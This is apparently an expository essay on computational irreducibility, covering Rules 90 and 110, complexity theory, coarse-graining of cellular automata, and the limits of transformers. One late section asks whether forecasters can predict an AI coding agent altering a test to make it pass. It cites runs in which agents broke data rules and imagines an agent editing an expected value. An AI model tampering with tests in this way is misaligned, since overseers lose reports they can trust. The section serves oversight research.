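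The number of black cells varies erratically from row to row. Row 999,999 has 4,096, which is 32 times as many as the next row. Computing every row up to the millionth would take about a trillion cell updates, according to a formula in Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011).

Rule 90 produces nested triangles when started from a single black cell, which suggests there might be a shortcut for computing later rows. When started from a random row, it produces rows that keep looking random, but one can still skip steps in the same way. The color of any cell in row 1,000,000 depends only on whether an odd or even number of 128 particular cells in the starting row are black.

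Rule 90 therefore belongs to the class that looks random but is reducible, so a random appearance is not enough to establish irreducibility. According to *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), a digest of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram's book itself contains a quick procedure for finding any cell under Rule 90. Tabatabaei Ghomi's summary of Wolfram as claiming that classes 3 and 4 have no shortcuts is therefore too strong.

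### Rule 110

No comparable shortcut is known for Rule 110, and some theorems help explain why. In 1985 Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 is universal. The computer scientist Matthew Cook proved it while working as Wolfram's assistant on the book, and published the proof in 2004 as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Cook showed that a cyclic tag system can imitate a universal Turing machine, and that Rule 110 can imitate that system. A cyclic tag system works on a string of 0s and 1s and cycles through a fixed list of shorter strings. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string and, if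 that symbol was a 1, adds the current list item to the end of the string. In Rule 110, moving structures similar to gliders represent the symbols, and their collisions do the deleting and adding.

Cook's construction needs a starting row with the program and its data in a central pattern, one pattern repeating forever to the left, and another to the right. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether the rule is universal when the starting pattern is finite. *A New Kind of Science* goes beyond Cook's proof by extending the principle of computational equivalence to "typical simple initial conditions".

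Researchers originally thought that Rule 110 would need exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine. If so, any run of Rule 110 that people could carry out would contain only a tiny computation, and we could infer little from its universality about how hard it is to predict. Neary and Woods showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) that the number of steps grows only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the length of the computation. It followed that predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is P-complete.

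P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard of feasibility. Predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is in P because a computer can run the steps in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so a very fast parallel method for it would provide one for every problem in P.

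With one processor for each cell, a parallel computer can produce a whole row in one round, so it needs a million rounds for a million rows. A method is "very fast" here if it uses a polynomial number of processors and its number of rounds grows only like a fixed power of the logarithm of $t$. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so such a method might need 20 rounds, or 400 (20 squared). Problems that have such methods form the class NC. Most computer scientists believe, but nobody has proved, that NC does not contain all of P. If they are right, no very fast parallel method exists for Rule 110. Rule 90 does have one. Processors can find any cell of row 1,000,000 in about seven rounds by adding up 128 cells in pairs.

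P-completeness does not mean that a predictor has to go through every step. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from Rule 110's universality that finding a cell in a later row "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". Even if P and NC differ, a parallel method might need only $\sqrt{t}$ rounds to predict $t$ steps, or 1,000 rounds for a million steps. P-completeness also leaves open whether a single processor could find the cell with much less total work than running the rule.

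### The time hierarchy theorem

The time hierarchy theorem sets a limit on shortcuts that does not depend on any unproved conjecture. It states that some problems can be solved in a certain amount of time but not in slightly less. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of problems that a two-tape Turing machine can solve in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in about $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input.

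The proof constructs a problem that defeats every fast method. Choose a limit of $f(n)$ steps, and write a program $D$ that takes the text of any yes-or-no program as its input. $D$ runs that program on its own text for up to $f(n)$ steps and then gives the opposite answer. Now suppose that some program $q$ could always give the same answer as $D$ within the limit. When the input is the text of $q$, $D$ runs $q$ and returns the opposite of its answer, so $q$ and $D$ disagree. Hence no program within the limit can match $D$ on every input. $D$ itself needs somewhat more than $f(n)$ steps, because imitating another program takes extra work. (Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every program will halt uses a similar reversal.)

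Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of roughly $\log^2 n$. A method that predicted every program on every input much faster than this would solve problems in less time than the theorem allows. This supports Wolfram's argument about predictors meant to work for everything.

Some runs of a universal system are easy to predict, and the theorem allows for this. Rule 110, for example, leaves an all-white row white forever. One could also set up its starting row to imitate a Turing machine that computes Rule 90 row by row. Rule 110 would then carry out a very long computation, but the seven jumps would give the same answer almost at once.

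The theorem does rule out a shortcut for Rule 110 that works for every starting row and is as good as Rule 90's. With such a shortcut, the work would grow only polynomially with the length of the description, including the digits of $t$. Rule 110 can simulate Turing machines with only polynomial slowdown, so the shortcut would solve in polynomial time problems that the theorem shows to require exponential time. This part of Wolfram's 1985 claim therefore holds without relying on any unproved conjecture.

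It is still much weaker than "almost as many steps". *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives bounds under which Rule 110 may take around $T^2 \log T$ steps to imitate $T$ steps of a Turing machine. So even if all $T$ machine steps are unavoidable, a method might predict $t$ steps of Rule 110 with work closer to $\sqrt{t}$ than to $t$.

### Counting steps

Taken literally, the idea that predicting a system takes as many steps as the system itself is false for every system. In Rule 110, for example, a cell's color after 10 steps depends only on a block of 21 cells in the starting row. A program can therefore store the result for each of the $2^{21}$ (about two million) possible blocks in a table and use it to produce every tenth row directly. A general theorem gives the same result for Turing machines. For any machine that takes $f(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, and any small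 number $\varepsilon$, another machine can do the same job in $\varepsilon f(n) + n$ steps. It uses a larger alphabet in which one symbol stands for a whole block of the old ones, so each step can change several old symbols at once.

Wolfram acknowledges in the book that a rule can always be set up to carry out several steps at once, but replies that such a rule is itself more complicated. This is reasonable, but it means that a precise claim has to ignore constant factors and describe how the work grows, so it applies only in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with programs that count bacteria after $n$ rounds of division. One program adds each new bacterium separately and so needs $2^n - 1$ additions. Another does work that grows only in proportion to $n$, but it has a large overhead in every round. The first program is faster until about the tenth generation.

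Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life that the mathematician Bill Gosper published in 1984, is hard to classify as either a simulation or a shortcut. It relies on the fact that influence spreads by at most one cell per step. An 8-by-8 square therefore determines the state of its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. Hashlife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8-by-8 arrangement reappears, anywhere on the grid and at any time. It then combines small squares into larger ones that reach further ahead. A square $2^k$ cells wide determines its center for $2^{k-2}$ steps.

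Hashlife can reach the trillionth step of a very repetitive pattern, such as a glider gun, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to simulate every step. For irregular debris, it finds few repetitions and can be slower than ordinary simulation. The algorithm resembles simulation because it uses only the rule and stored results from earlier computation, yet it can skip nearly all the steps. How much it skips depends on the pattern, even under the same rule.

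A further complication is that some problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for certain problems, any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. These problems are artificial. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) restricts his definition of irreducibility to functions that have a fastest program, up to a constant factor.

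### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye distinguish two conditions in Wolfram's idea. The speed condition is that no program can find row $n$ substantially faster than a program that computes all the rows in order. The path condition is that every program that finds row $n$ has to compute the earlier rows first.

A program can do as much work as a step-by-step computation without producing the same intermediate results. For example, a program that computes the factorial $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$ can multiply the numbers in any order, so it may perform all $n-1$ multiplications without producing the factorials of the smaller numbers. Zwirn and Delahaye want irreducibility to also rule out skipping the intermediate results in this way.

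The definition allows a program to pass through close substitutes for the rows, because requiring exactly the same path would be too strict. For example, a program could compute every row of Rule 110 with black and white exchanged and switch the colors back at the end. This would not be a shortcut, even though the program would never write down the original earlier rows.

Let $E_n$ be row $n$. A program approximates a simulation if, on its way to $E_n$, it produces data $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$ in order, and a single fixed procedure can turn each $r_i$ into $E_i$ quickly. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that can compute $E_n$ for all $n$ approximates a simulation in this sense. In the 2011 version, "quickly" meant in a vanishing share of the average time per row. Zwirn relaxed this in 2013, because just writing down a row of $2n+1$ cells takes about as long as that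 average. His revised condition is that the conversion takes at most

$$F(n) = O\!\left(\frac{T^*(n)}{n}\right)$$

steps, where $T^*(n)$ is the time that the best program takes to compute $E_n$, and the letter $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

The path condition implies the speed condition. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton approximates a simulation, so adding the conversion procedure after each $r_i$ makes it print every row. The modified program is a full simulation, so it cannot be substantially faster than the best simulation. Since the conversions together increase the running time by at most a constant factor, the original program cannot be substantially faster either.

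Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any particular system meets the definition. They list possible candidates, including Rules 30 and 110, the factorials, and the powers of two written in decimal. The powers of two are a poor choice because repeated squaring skips almost all the powers in between. Ten squarings turn 2 into $2^{1024}$, and with fast multiplication this takes far less time than writing out every power. Zwirn (2013) makes the same observation about powers of three and proposes other candidates, such as the number of starting patterns, among the first $n$ on some list, that are still alive after $n$ steps of the Game of Life. He adds that no rigorous proof has yet been found.

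Ten years later, Zwirn (2023) wrote in *Explaining Emergence* that still nobody had rigorously shown Rule 110 or Langton's ant to be irreducible. Langton's ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, changes the square's color and steps forward. On an all-white grid it wanders irregularly for about 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. From then on, simple arithmetic gives its position at any later time, so with this starting grid the ant cannot be irreducible, though someone who watched only the first 9,000 steps might well conclude that it is.

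### Reviews of *A New Kind of Science*

Critics of Wolfram's book generally accepted that Rule 110 is universal but doubted that this was as important as he claimed. In a 2002 review, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered some of Wolfram's questions about computational complexity with standard methods of theoretical computer science. He also argued that Wolfram's proposals for fundamental physics cannot be compatible with both special relativity and the results of Bell tests, which are experiments on entangled particles.

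Other critics called the principle of computational equivalence vague and said it ignores complexity theory's distinctions between levels of difficulty. This objection seems right, and Wolfram's own 1985 paper shows why the distinctions matter. A ring of $N$ black or white cells has $2^N$ possible states, so it must start repeating itself within $2^N$ steps. For a universal automaton, finding out what eventually happens on such a ring is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that these problems are harder than those in P, though this too is unproven. Predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is only P-complete, yet the principle groups both tasks together as the behavior of systems that are not obviously simple.

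The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that two computers may be equal in power without running equivalent programs. This is a real gap in the argument from universality to irreducibility, because a universal system can be solving an easy problem. The physicist Steven Weinberg complained that nobody had satisfactorily explained any real-world system with Wolfram's methods. The mathematician Steven Krantz similarly argued that cellular automata that produce leopard-like spots do not show how a leopard gets its spots. The last two criticisms concern the use of Wolfram's book in science, and they would stand even if someone proved Rule 110 irreducible.

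### Proved and conjectured

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Rule 90 has a shortcut from every starting row | Proved |
| Rule 110 is universal | Proved by Cook for starting rows with endlessly repeating sides; open for finite patterns |
| Predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 is P-complete | Proved by Neary and Woods |
| Rule 110 has no very fast parallel shortcut | True if P and NC differ, which is widely believed but unproved |
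| No method predicts all programs much faster than running them | Proved, by the time hierarchy theorem |
| Rule 30 or Rule 110 is irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense | Open |
| Almost every system that is not obviously simple is universal and irreducible | Wolfram's conjecture |

Wolfram concedes in *A New Kind of Science* that one normally cannot tell whether a particular method of computation is the most efficient. Decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut for Rule 30 are some evidence that none exists, but someone who hadn't noticed Rule 90's connection with Pascal's triangle might have cited similar evidence against a shortcut for Rule 90.

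All of these results also concern the exact colors of cells. Some apparently irreducible automata become predictable after coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells and discards some detail.

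## Does irreducibility rule out approximate prediction?

Irreducibility is a claim about exact results, but a forecaster may need only a rough result, or a method that is right most of the time. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility does not rule out such forecasts. He maintains that, under any precise definition, it rules out only prediction for all cases at once, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision. Successful predictions in science never meet these standards, so a process can be irreducible and still count as predictable.

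### What each definition excludes

The reading of irreducibility that Tabatabaei Ghomi considers closest to Wolfram's writings rests on the halting problem. No single algorithm can determine, for every input, whether a universal machine will stop. But several algorithms could each answer correctly for a broad class of inputs, and together they might cover most of the cases people care about. The theorem excludes only a "Grand Algorithm of Everything", which scientists don't need.

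Definitions of irreducibility like Zwirn and Delahaye's apply only in the long run, so over any finite run a method with less overhead may finish before the system does. This helps a forecaster only modestly, because even if a program runs ten times as fast as the system, its work still grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Other writers call a process irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through $n$ towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need $10^{62}$ centuries for 100 towns. That estimate can only apply to checking every possible trip, because researchers have found provably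 shortest trips through tens of thousands of towns. This correction supports his argument that people routinely handle NP-hard problems by accepting approximate solutions. They seat wedding guests and reconstruct evolutionary trees this way, and in one experiment even an amoeba found reasonable solutions quickly.

These examples do not carry over easily to yes-or-no questions. A trip 5% longer than the shortest is nearly as good, but an answer to whether an agent altered a test is either right or wrong. A forecaster can only hope to be right in most cases, and for some systems even that is probably impossible. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles a string of bits so thoroughly that cryptographers know no way to predict any bit of the result without computing it. Suppose a program applies such a function to its own output a million times. As far as anyone knows, someone who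 has the program and the starting string can predict the first bit of the final result no better than a coin toss unless they carry out all million applications. (The share of starting strings that lead to a 1 is still predictable, at about half.) Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument therefore shows that irreducible processes are sometimes predictable, but not that they generally are.

### Grading a forecast

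To show that prediction comes in degrees, Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. For $n$ forecasts of an event with $r$ possible outcomes, the score is

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(p_{ij} - E_{ij})^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. He imagines four forecasters over ten days, on all of which it rains.

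| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% rain every day | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% rain on six days, 60% sun on four | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% rain on six days, 90% sun on four | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% sun every day | 2 |

Cautious and Bold favor the right outcome on the same six days. Bold's penalty is 0.02 for each of those days and 1.62 for each mistake, compared with 0.32 and 0.72 for Cautious. Someone who gave rain a 50% chance every day would get a penalty of 0.5 per day. On average, Bold does worse than that and Cautious does only slightly better.

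One could also score forecasts on their precision, how far ahead they reach, or the range of conditions they cover. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that even the best science falls short of the maximum on all these scales. Many laws are probabilistic, instruments are noisy, ordinary computers store only seven to sixteen digits of a number, and small errors can grow until they make the forecast useless.

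### A dilemma for Bedau

Bedau holds that only simulation can derive a weakly emergent property, and in 2008 he specified that he meant an accurate and complete derivation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that if Bedau insists on perfect accuracy and completeness, every physical system is emergent, because nobody can know all of a system's future states perfectly without running it. But if Bedau accepts less, Tabatabaei Ghomi argues, irreducibility no longer guarantees that simulation is the only way to derive the property.

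A formula gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, but no such formula exists for the ball in a pinball machine. Even if nobody can find the ball's exact position in every game without playing the game out, a "pinball genius" might still make predictions that are nearly always close.

The claim that perfect standards make everything emergent fails for automata and computer programs, including AI agents, though it is plausible for physical objects, whose exact state nobody can measure. Bedau's definition takes the external conditions as given, so measurement errors do not count, and some programs have perfectly accurate shortcuts. For example, seven jumps give every cell in the millionth row of Rule 90. Even the strictest standard therefore separates Rule 90 from systems without such a shortcut. The other half of the dilemma is stronger, because even if nobody can shorten an exact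 derivation, it remains open how good an estimate that takes little computation could be.

### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Experiments by Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a cellular automaton can have predictable aspects even if its details are irreducible. They tried to replace each of the 256 elementary rules with a rule for larger blocks of cells, and reported the work in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* and, at greater length, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

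They divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and choose a projection $P$, which assigns a color to every possible block. At least two different blocks must receive the same color, so the projection discards information. They then run the original rule for $N$ steps on every possible arrangement of three neighboring blocks. If the new color of the middle block depends only on the three old colors, these results define a coarse automaton. If it also depends on the discarded details, they try another projection or block size.

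With $f$ for the original rule and $g$ for the coarse one, the requirement is that

$$P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x))$$

for every starting row $x$. One can run the original for $N$ steps and then discard the detail, or discard the detail first and run the coarse rule for one step, and the result is the same. The coarse prediction covers less than the original, but whatever it covers is exactly right.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbors were black, or if one neighbor was black and the other two cells were white. From a random start, the rule keeps producing patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and color a block black only if all three cells are black. This works because three adjacent cells can turn black together only if they and the cell on each side of them were all black. Solid black regions therefore lose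 one cell at each end per step. The coarse automaton is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbors were black, so its behavior is trivial to predict.

Israeli and Goldenfeld used this method to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. They suspect their computers were too slow to find the right projections for these rules, but they have not ruled out a deeper reason.

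### How much information survives

The count of 240 includes coarse versions that keep almost everything and others that keep almost nothing.

| Original rule | Coarse version | What the coarse version tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 184, a simple traffic model | Three colors for pairs of cells | The number of cars in each pair, and so where the road is jammed or empty |
| Rule 146 | Rule 128 | Where blocks of three are all black |
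| A universal automaton by Albert and Culik | Four colors that never change | Three kinds of persistent structure |
| Rule 110 | 63 colors for blocks of six | Nearly everything |
| Rule 110 | Rule 0 | Whether one particular block of five appears |

The results for Rule 110 matter most here because Rule 110 is the only elementary rule that anyone has proved universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat universality as enough for irreducibility, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. A block of six cells has 64 possible states, and the 63-color version merges just two of them. With blocks of twelve, merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 states, more than a quarter, but identifying one of the remaining 2,965 still takes about 11.5 bits instead of 12. The merged states differ only in ways that have no later effect, so the coarse automaton is as complex as the original.

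Rule 0 turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 can be reduced to Rule 0 because Rule 110 can never produce the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so that sequence can occur only in the starting row. If a projection colors this block black and all other blocks white, the coarse picture is white from the first coarse step onward. This prediction is correct for every starting row and for all time, but it is the same for every run, so it gives no information about how runs differ.

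Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this when they call the coarse dynamics predictable "however trivial". Some later accounts omit this qualification. *Prediction* (2010) reports that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at the coarse level. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites the same reduction and concludes that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. The 63-color version is a counterexample because it is coarse-grained but no easier to predict in the long run.

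Rule 146 lies between these extremes, but its coarse version also quickly becomes uninformative. After $k$ coarse steps, a block can be black only if $3(2k+1)$ neighboring cells were all black at the start. For a random starting row, the chance of this is 1 in 32,768 after two coarse steps, which correspond to six ordinary steps. By then the coarse forecast is white almost everywhere, while the cells keep forming random-looking patterns.

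A predictable aspect of a system can also be unrelated to the aspect someone cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell contains a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The digits are easy to predict, but knowing them gives no information about the letters.

Bedau's microdynamic $D$ and the function $h$, which checks a microstate for the property of interest, make it possible to state what a forecaster needs. A projection $P$ is useful if there are functions $B$ and $\eta$ such that

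$$P(D(x)) = B(P(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(x) = \eta(P(x))$$

and if finding $P(x)$ and applying $B$ takes much less work than simulation. The equation on the left means that the coarse description determines its own future, and the one on the right means that it retains the property. Rule 0 satisfies the left-hand equation but loses almost every property of Rule 110. A projection that discards nothing satisfies both equations but saves no work. Another empty solution is to let $P$ label each state with the eventual outcome of the run, because finding the label would require running the system.

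### Order above an irreducible process

In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, the philosopher Philippe Huneman (2008) regards irreducible details and orderly large-scale behavior as compatible parts of emergence. He starts from Bedau's idea that an emergent result can be reached only by simulation. Like Berenstain, he sees that this idea alone would make many random patterns emergent, whereas scientists use the word for cases where order appears, such as traffic jams, fashions and segregated neighborhoods.

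Huneman separates the orderly cases using filters that the physicists James Crutchfield and James Hanson helped develop. A filter removes the regular background from an automaton's history and leaves the boundaries between regions. These boundaries often behave like particles that move and collide, and one can then describe the process through the collisions. For Rule 22 with a random start, filtering reveals no such regions, and Huneman counts the process as merely chaotic.

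Huneman also argues that irreducibility does not depend on human abilities. He cites a theorem by Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis about a collection of automata that all receive the same input, 0 or 1, at each step. A global rule chooses the input according to how many automata are in each state. If the rule never refers to a particular state, as when it sends 0 whenever all states are equally common, a computer can predict the system in polynomial time. If the rule does refer to particular states, prediction is PSPACE-complete. Assuming that P and PSPACE differ, the second problem is objectively harder. But like the other complexity results, the theorem concerns exact answers in the hardest cases.

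Huneman's *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution* (2012) distinguishes objective unpredictability from the predictions that remain possible at the emergent level. Researchers often make such predictions by running many simulations with different settings and noting which qualitative results recur.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility contributes little to Huneman's account. If Huneman means that nobody can predict the details of an emergent phenomenon at all, irreducibility does not guarantee that. If he means that nobody can predict them perfectly, the same is true of every natural phenomenon, so the criterion cannot explain any observable difference between emergent phenomena and others. Huneman could instead say that a phenomenon is more emergent the more coarse-graining it takes to make it predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi prefers this version, but irreducibility provides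 no scale for measuring degrees of emergence.

Another reason for caution about Huneman's combination is that order at a higher level does not always make outcomes easy to predict. In Cook's proof, for example, the moving structures in Rule 110 called particles do the computing. A forecaster who tracks particles instead of cells has fewer things to follow, but may still have to follow every collision.

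### Measuring the amount of simulation

If irreducibility does not separate the predictable from the unpredictable, one could measure how much simulation a prediction takes. The philosopher Paul Hovda proposed such a measure in 2008. As Tabatabaei Ghomi explains it, the more computation it takes to derive a fact about a system by simulation, the more emergent that fact is.

However, the amount depends on the formal system used for the derivation. For example, with axioms that include mathematical induction, one can prove that a lone glider moves regularly, then find its position after four million steps by division. Without induction, the derivation may have to go through all four million steps. Hovda concedes this, though he leaves open that different formal systems might rank facts in the same order.

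Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measure partly reflects arbitrary choices and that nobody could use it to compare phenomena from sciences with different formalisms. This is a serious problem for a theory of what emergence is, but a smaller one for a forecaster, who can time each method on their own computer and software.

### A good description may be hard to find

Coarse-graining works only if someone finds a suitable projection, and the number of candidates grows extremely fast with block size. For blocks of $N$ cells there are $2^{2^N} - 2$ projections onto two colors, excluding the two that give every block the same color. That is 65,534 for blocks of four, about 4.3 billion for blocks of five and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for blocks of six. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked all of them only up to blocks of four. They also devised a faster search that merges two states and then makes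 any further mergers needed for consistency. This search will find a valid projection if one exists for a given block size, but not necessarily one that retains a chosen property.

They also give evidence that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. Much of this evidence concerns reductions to Rule 0, which only require that some block never appears after the start. In a separate experiment with randomly generated rules, they excluded such lopsided projections and still found that rules with short descriptions were usually easy to coarse-grain. Neither experiment tests whether the coarse versions retain anything of interest.

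A good coarse description may exist even if nobody can derive it from the rules for the parts. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, studied the Game of Life with mean-field models, which replace the arrangement of cells with averages. These models predicted large-scale properties well once fitted to simulation data, but a model built from the rule for individual cells failed. As with Bedau's regularity for 3-3 Life, people learned how to predict the system by watching it run.

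*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, claims that this situation is normal. It describes several barriers to getting a concise large-scale model from a system's known rules. Simulation may take too much computation, there may be no shortcut, and questions about systems of unlimited size may be undecidable. The preprint mainly claims that a concise model may not exist, and that no general algorithm can find one even where it does.

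The argument about existence uses an automaton that imitates a universal Turing machine, with a coarse description that records only the symbol under the machine's reading head. If the machine reads along its tape, the coarse history is the string written there. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so most of these histories have no concise model. The proof is sound, but all the unpredictability comes from the starting state. A forecaster who could see the tape could read the coarse history from it, so the obstacle in this example is a lack of information.

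The argument about search rests on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute for every string. So no algorithm can always find the coarse-graining that best compresses a system's history, or always come within a fixed number of bits of the best compression. Tabatabaei Ghomi's reply to irreducibility also applies here. The theorem rules out only a method that finds the best description in every case, and a forecaster can manage with a good description of the case at hand. A program can try short models one after another, give each a limited time, and eventually reach any model that fits the data within that limit. The practical obstacle is computing time, because each additional bit of model length doubles the number of candidates.

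The preprint also explains why some coarse descriptions work well. Averages over many weakly related quantities are stable, so a few numbers can describe a gas with $10^{23}$ molecules.

### Whether the agent alters the test

Forecasters can estimate the frequency $q$ of altered tests by sampling, because $q$ is an average, like the averages that describe a gas. But a single altered test may depend on one sentence in an error message or on one token.

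A forecaster who knows only the frequency $q$ and states it as the probability for every run has an expected Brier score of $2q(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.6, this is 0.48, the same as Cautious. In the 312 runs by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 10 broke the rules about data, so giving every run a 3.2% chance of a violation would have scored about 0.062. Declaring every run safe with complete confidence would have scored 0.064. Both scores look excellent, but whether a graded prediction is good enough depends on its use. An estimate of 3.2% may be enough to decide whether to deploy an agent, but a reviewer cannot use it to choose which run to inspect.

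To predict single runs better, a forecaster needs a coarse description of the run that keeps the factors that lead the agent to alter the test. Some coarse descriptions are uninformative, like the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0. For example, a forecaster can be nearly certain that every run will end in a final message or at a limit set by the scaffold, but this doesn't help predict whether the agent will alter the test. A more promising description might record how many repairs have failed, whether the agent has opened the test file, and whether it has permission to change the file. If the agent has no permission and cannot obtain it, that is enough to predict that it won't alter the test.

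In other runs, such a summary may group together cases that turn out differently. Suppose two runs have each had three failed repairs, but in one the agent has just read a comment saying that the expected value is out of date. The summary is the same for both, although the comment may make the agent much more likely to alter the test. Adding comments to the summary would fix this case but not others like it, and a summary that included every detail that might matter would be the full text again. Researchers may find a compact description that works, perhaps in variables inside the network, but the existence of some predictable coarse description is no evidence that this compact one exists.

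A researcher can easily test a candidate summary by grouping past runs that share the same summary and checking whether they end alike. For a behavior as rare as 10 in 312, this takes many runs, because most groups will contain no altered tests.

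## Is a language-model agent computationally irreducible or undecidable?

Nobody has proved that a language-model agent is computationally irreducible. Whether questions about its behavior are undecidable depends mainly on whether the agent's time and memory are limited. The relevant theorems cover a single forward pass, networks that generate long texts, and networks with an external memory. The last two can carry out more kinds of computation than a single pass, but the theorems about them rely on idealized assumptions that real agents do not meet.

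### One forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are networks with a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention combines information from different positions in the text by taking weighted averages, and then a second step transforms the result at each position separately. The layers have to run in order, but a chip can compute all the positions within a layer at the same time. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't change the number of layers.

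Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that this design limits one forward pass to solving problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of levels and a polynomial number of gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then joins the circuits together. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, the whole circuit has a fixed number of levels.

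TC⁰ is part of P, and most computer scientists believe that it is much smaller, though nobody has proved that the two differ. If they do, then one pass cannot solve some problems that take a long chain of dependent steps, such as working out whether a long list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. It would also be unable to predict arbitrarily many steps of Rule 110, because that problem is P-complete.

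The theorem describes what happens as texts get longer, and it assumes that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Real networks use a fixed precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, this reduces the class to AC⁰, whose circuits cannot determine whether most of a long string of bits are 1s. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) instead considers precision "far beyond what is practical". None of these results settles whether a particular network can solve a problem of a particular size. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer may easily solve short instances of problems outside TC⁰.

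A forward pass always ends after a known amount of computation, so a forecaster never faces an undecidable question about its output. In principle, a table could list the output for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of 256,000 tokens, the table would have about $10^{1{,}280{,}000}$ rows.

### Generated text as working memory

A network that generates text can store intermediate results in its earlier tokens, a case the 2022 theorem does not cover. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), by the same researchers, shows how much computing power the extra tokens add. For an input of length $n$, about $\log n$ extra tokens add very little. A number of tokens proportional to $n$ lets a suitable transformer imitate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one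 symbol at a time. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, one step per token. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the tokens record the history of the computation, and the network reconstructs the tape from them. It adds up the head's recorded moves to find its current position, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

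Generating $t$ tokens is therefore enough for $t$ steps of a Turing machine. In the other direction, an ordinary computer can generate $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps. If $\text{CoT}(t)$ stands for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ generated tokens, then

$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count.

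An idealized transformer can simulate a universal Turing machine, so by the time hierarchy theorem, no method can predict the result of $t$ generated tokens for every prompt in much less than $t$ steps. Direct generation takes around $t^2$ steps, however, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. A method that needed only about $t$ steps would save nearly all of that work without contradicting the theorem. Rule 110 has a similar gap between the lower bound and the number of steps direct simulation takes.

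*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with fixed precision can evaluate a circuit of $T$ gates by generating $T$ tokens, so the extra power it gains from generating tokens does not depend on growing precision. However, the list of numbers that represents each token must get longer as the input grows.

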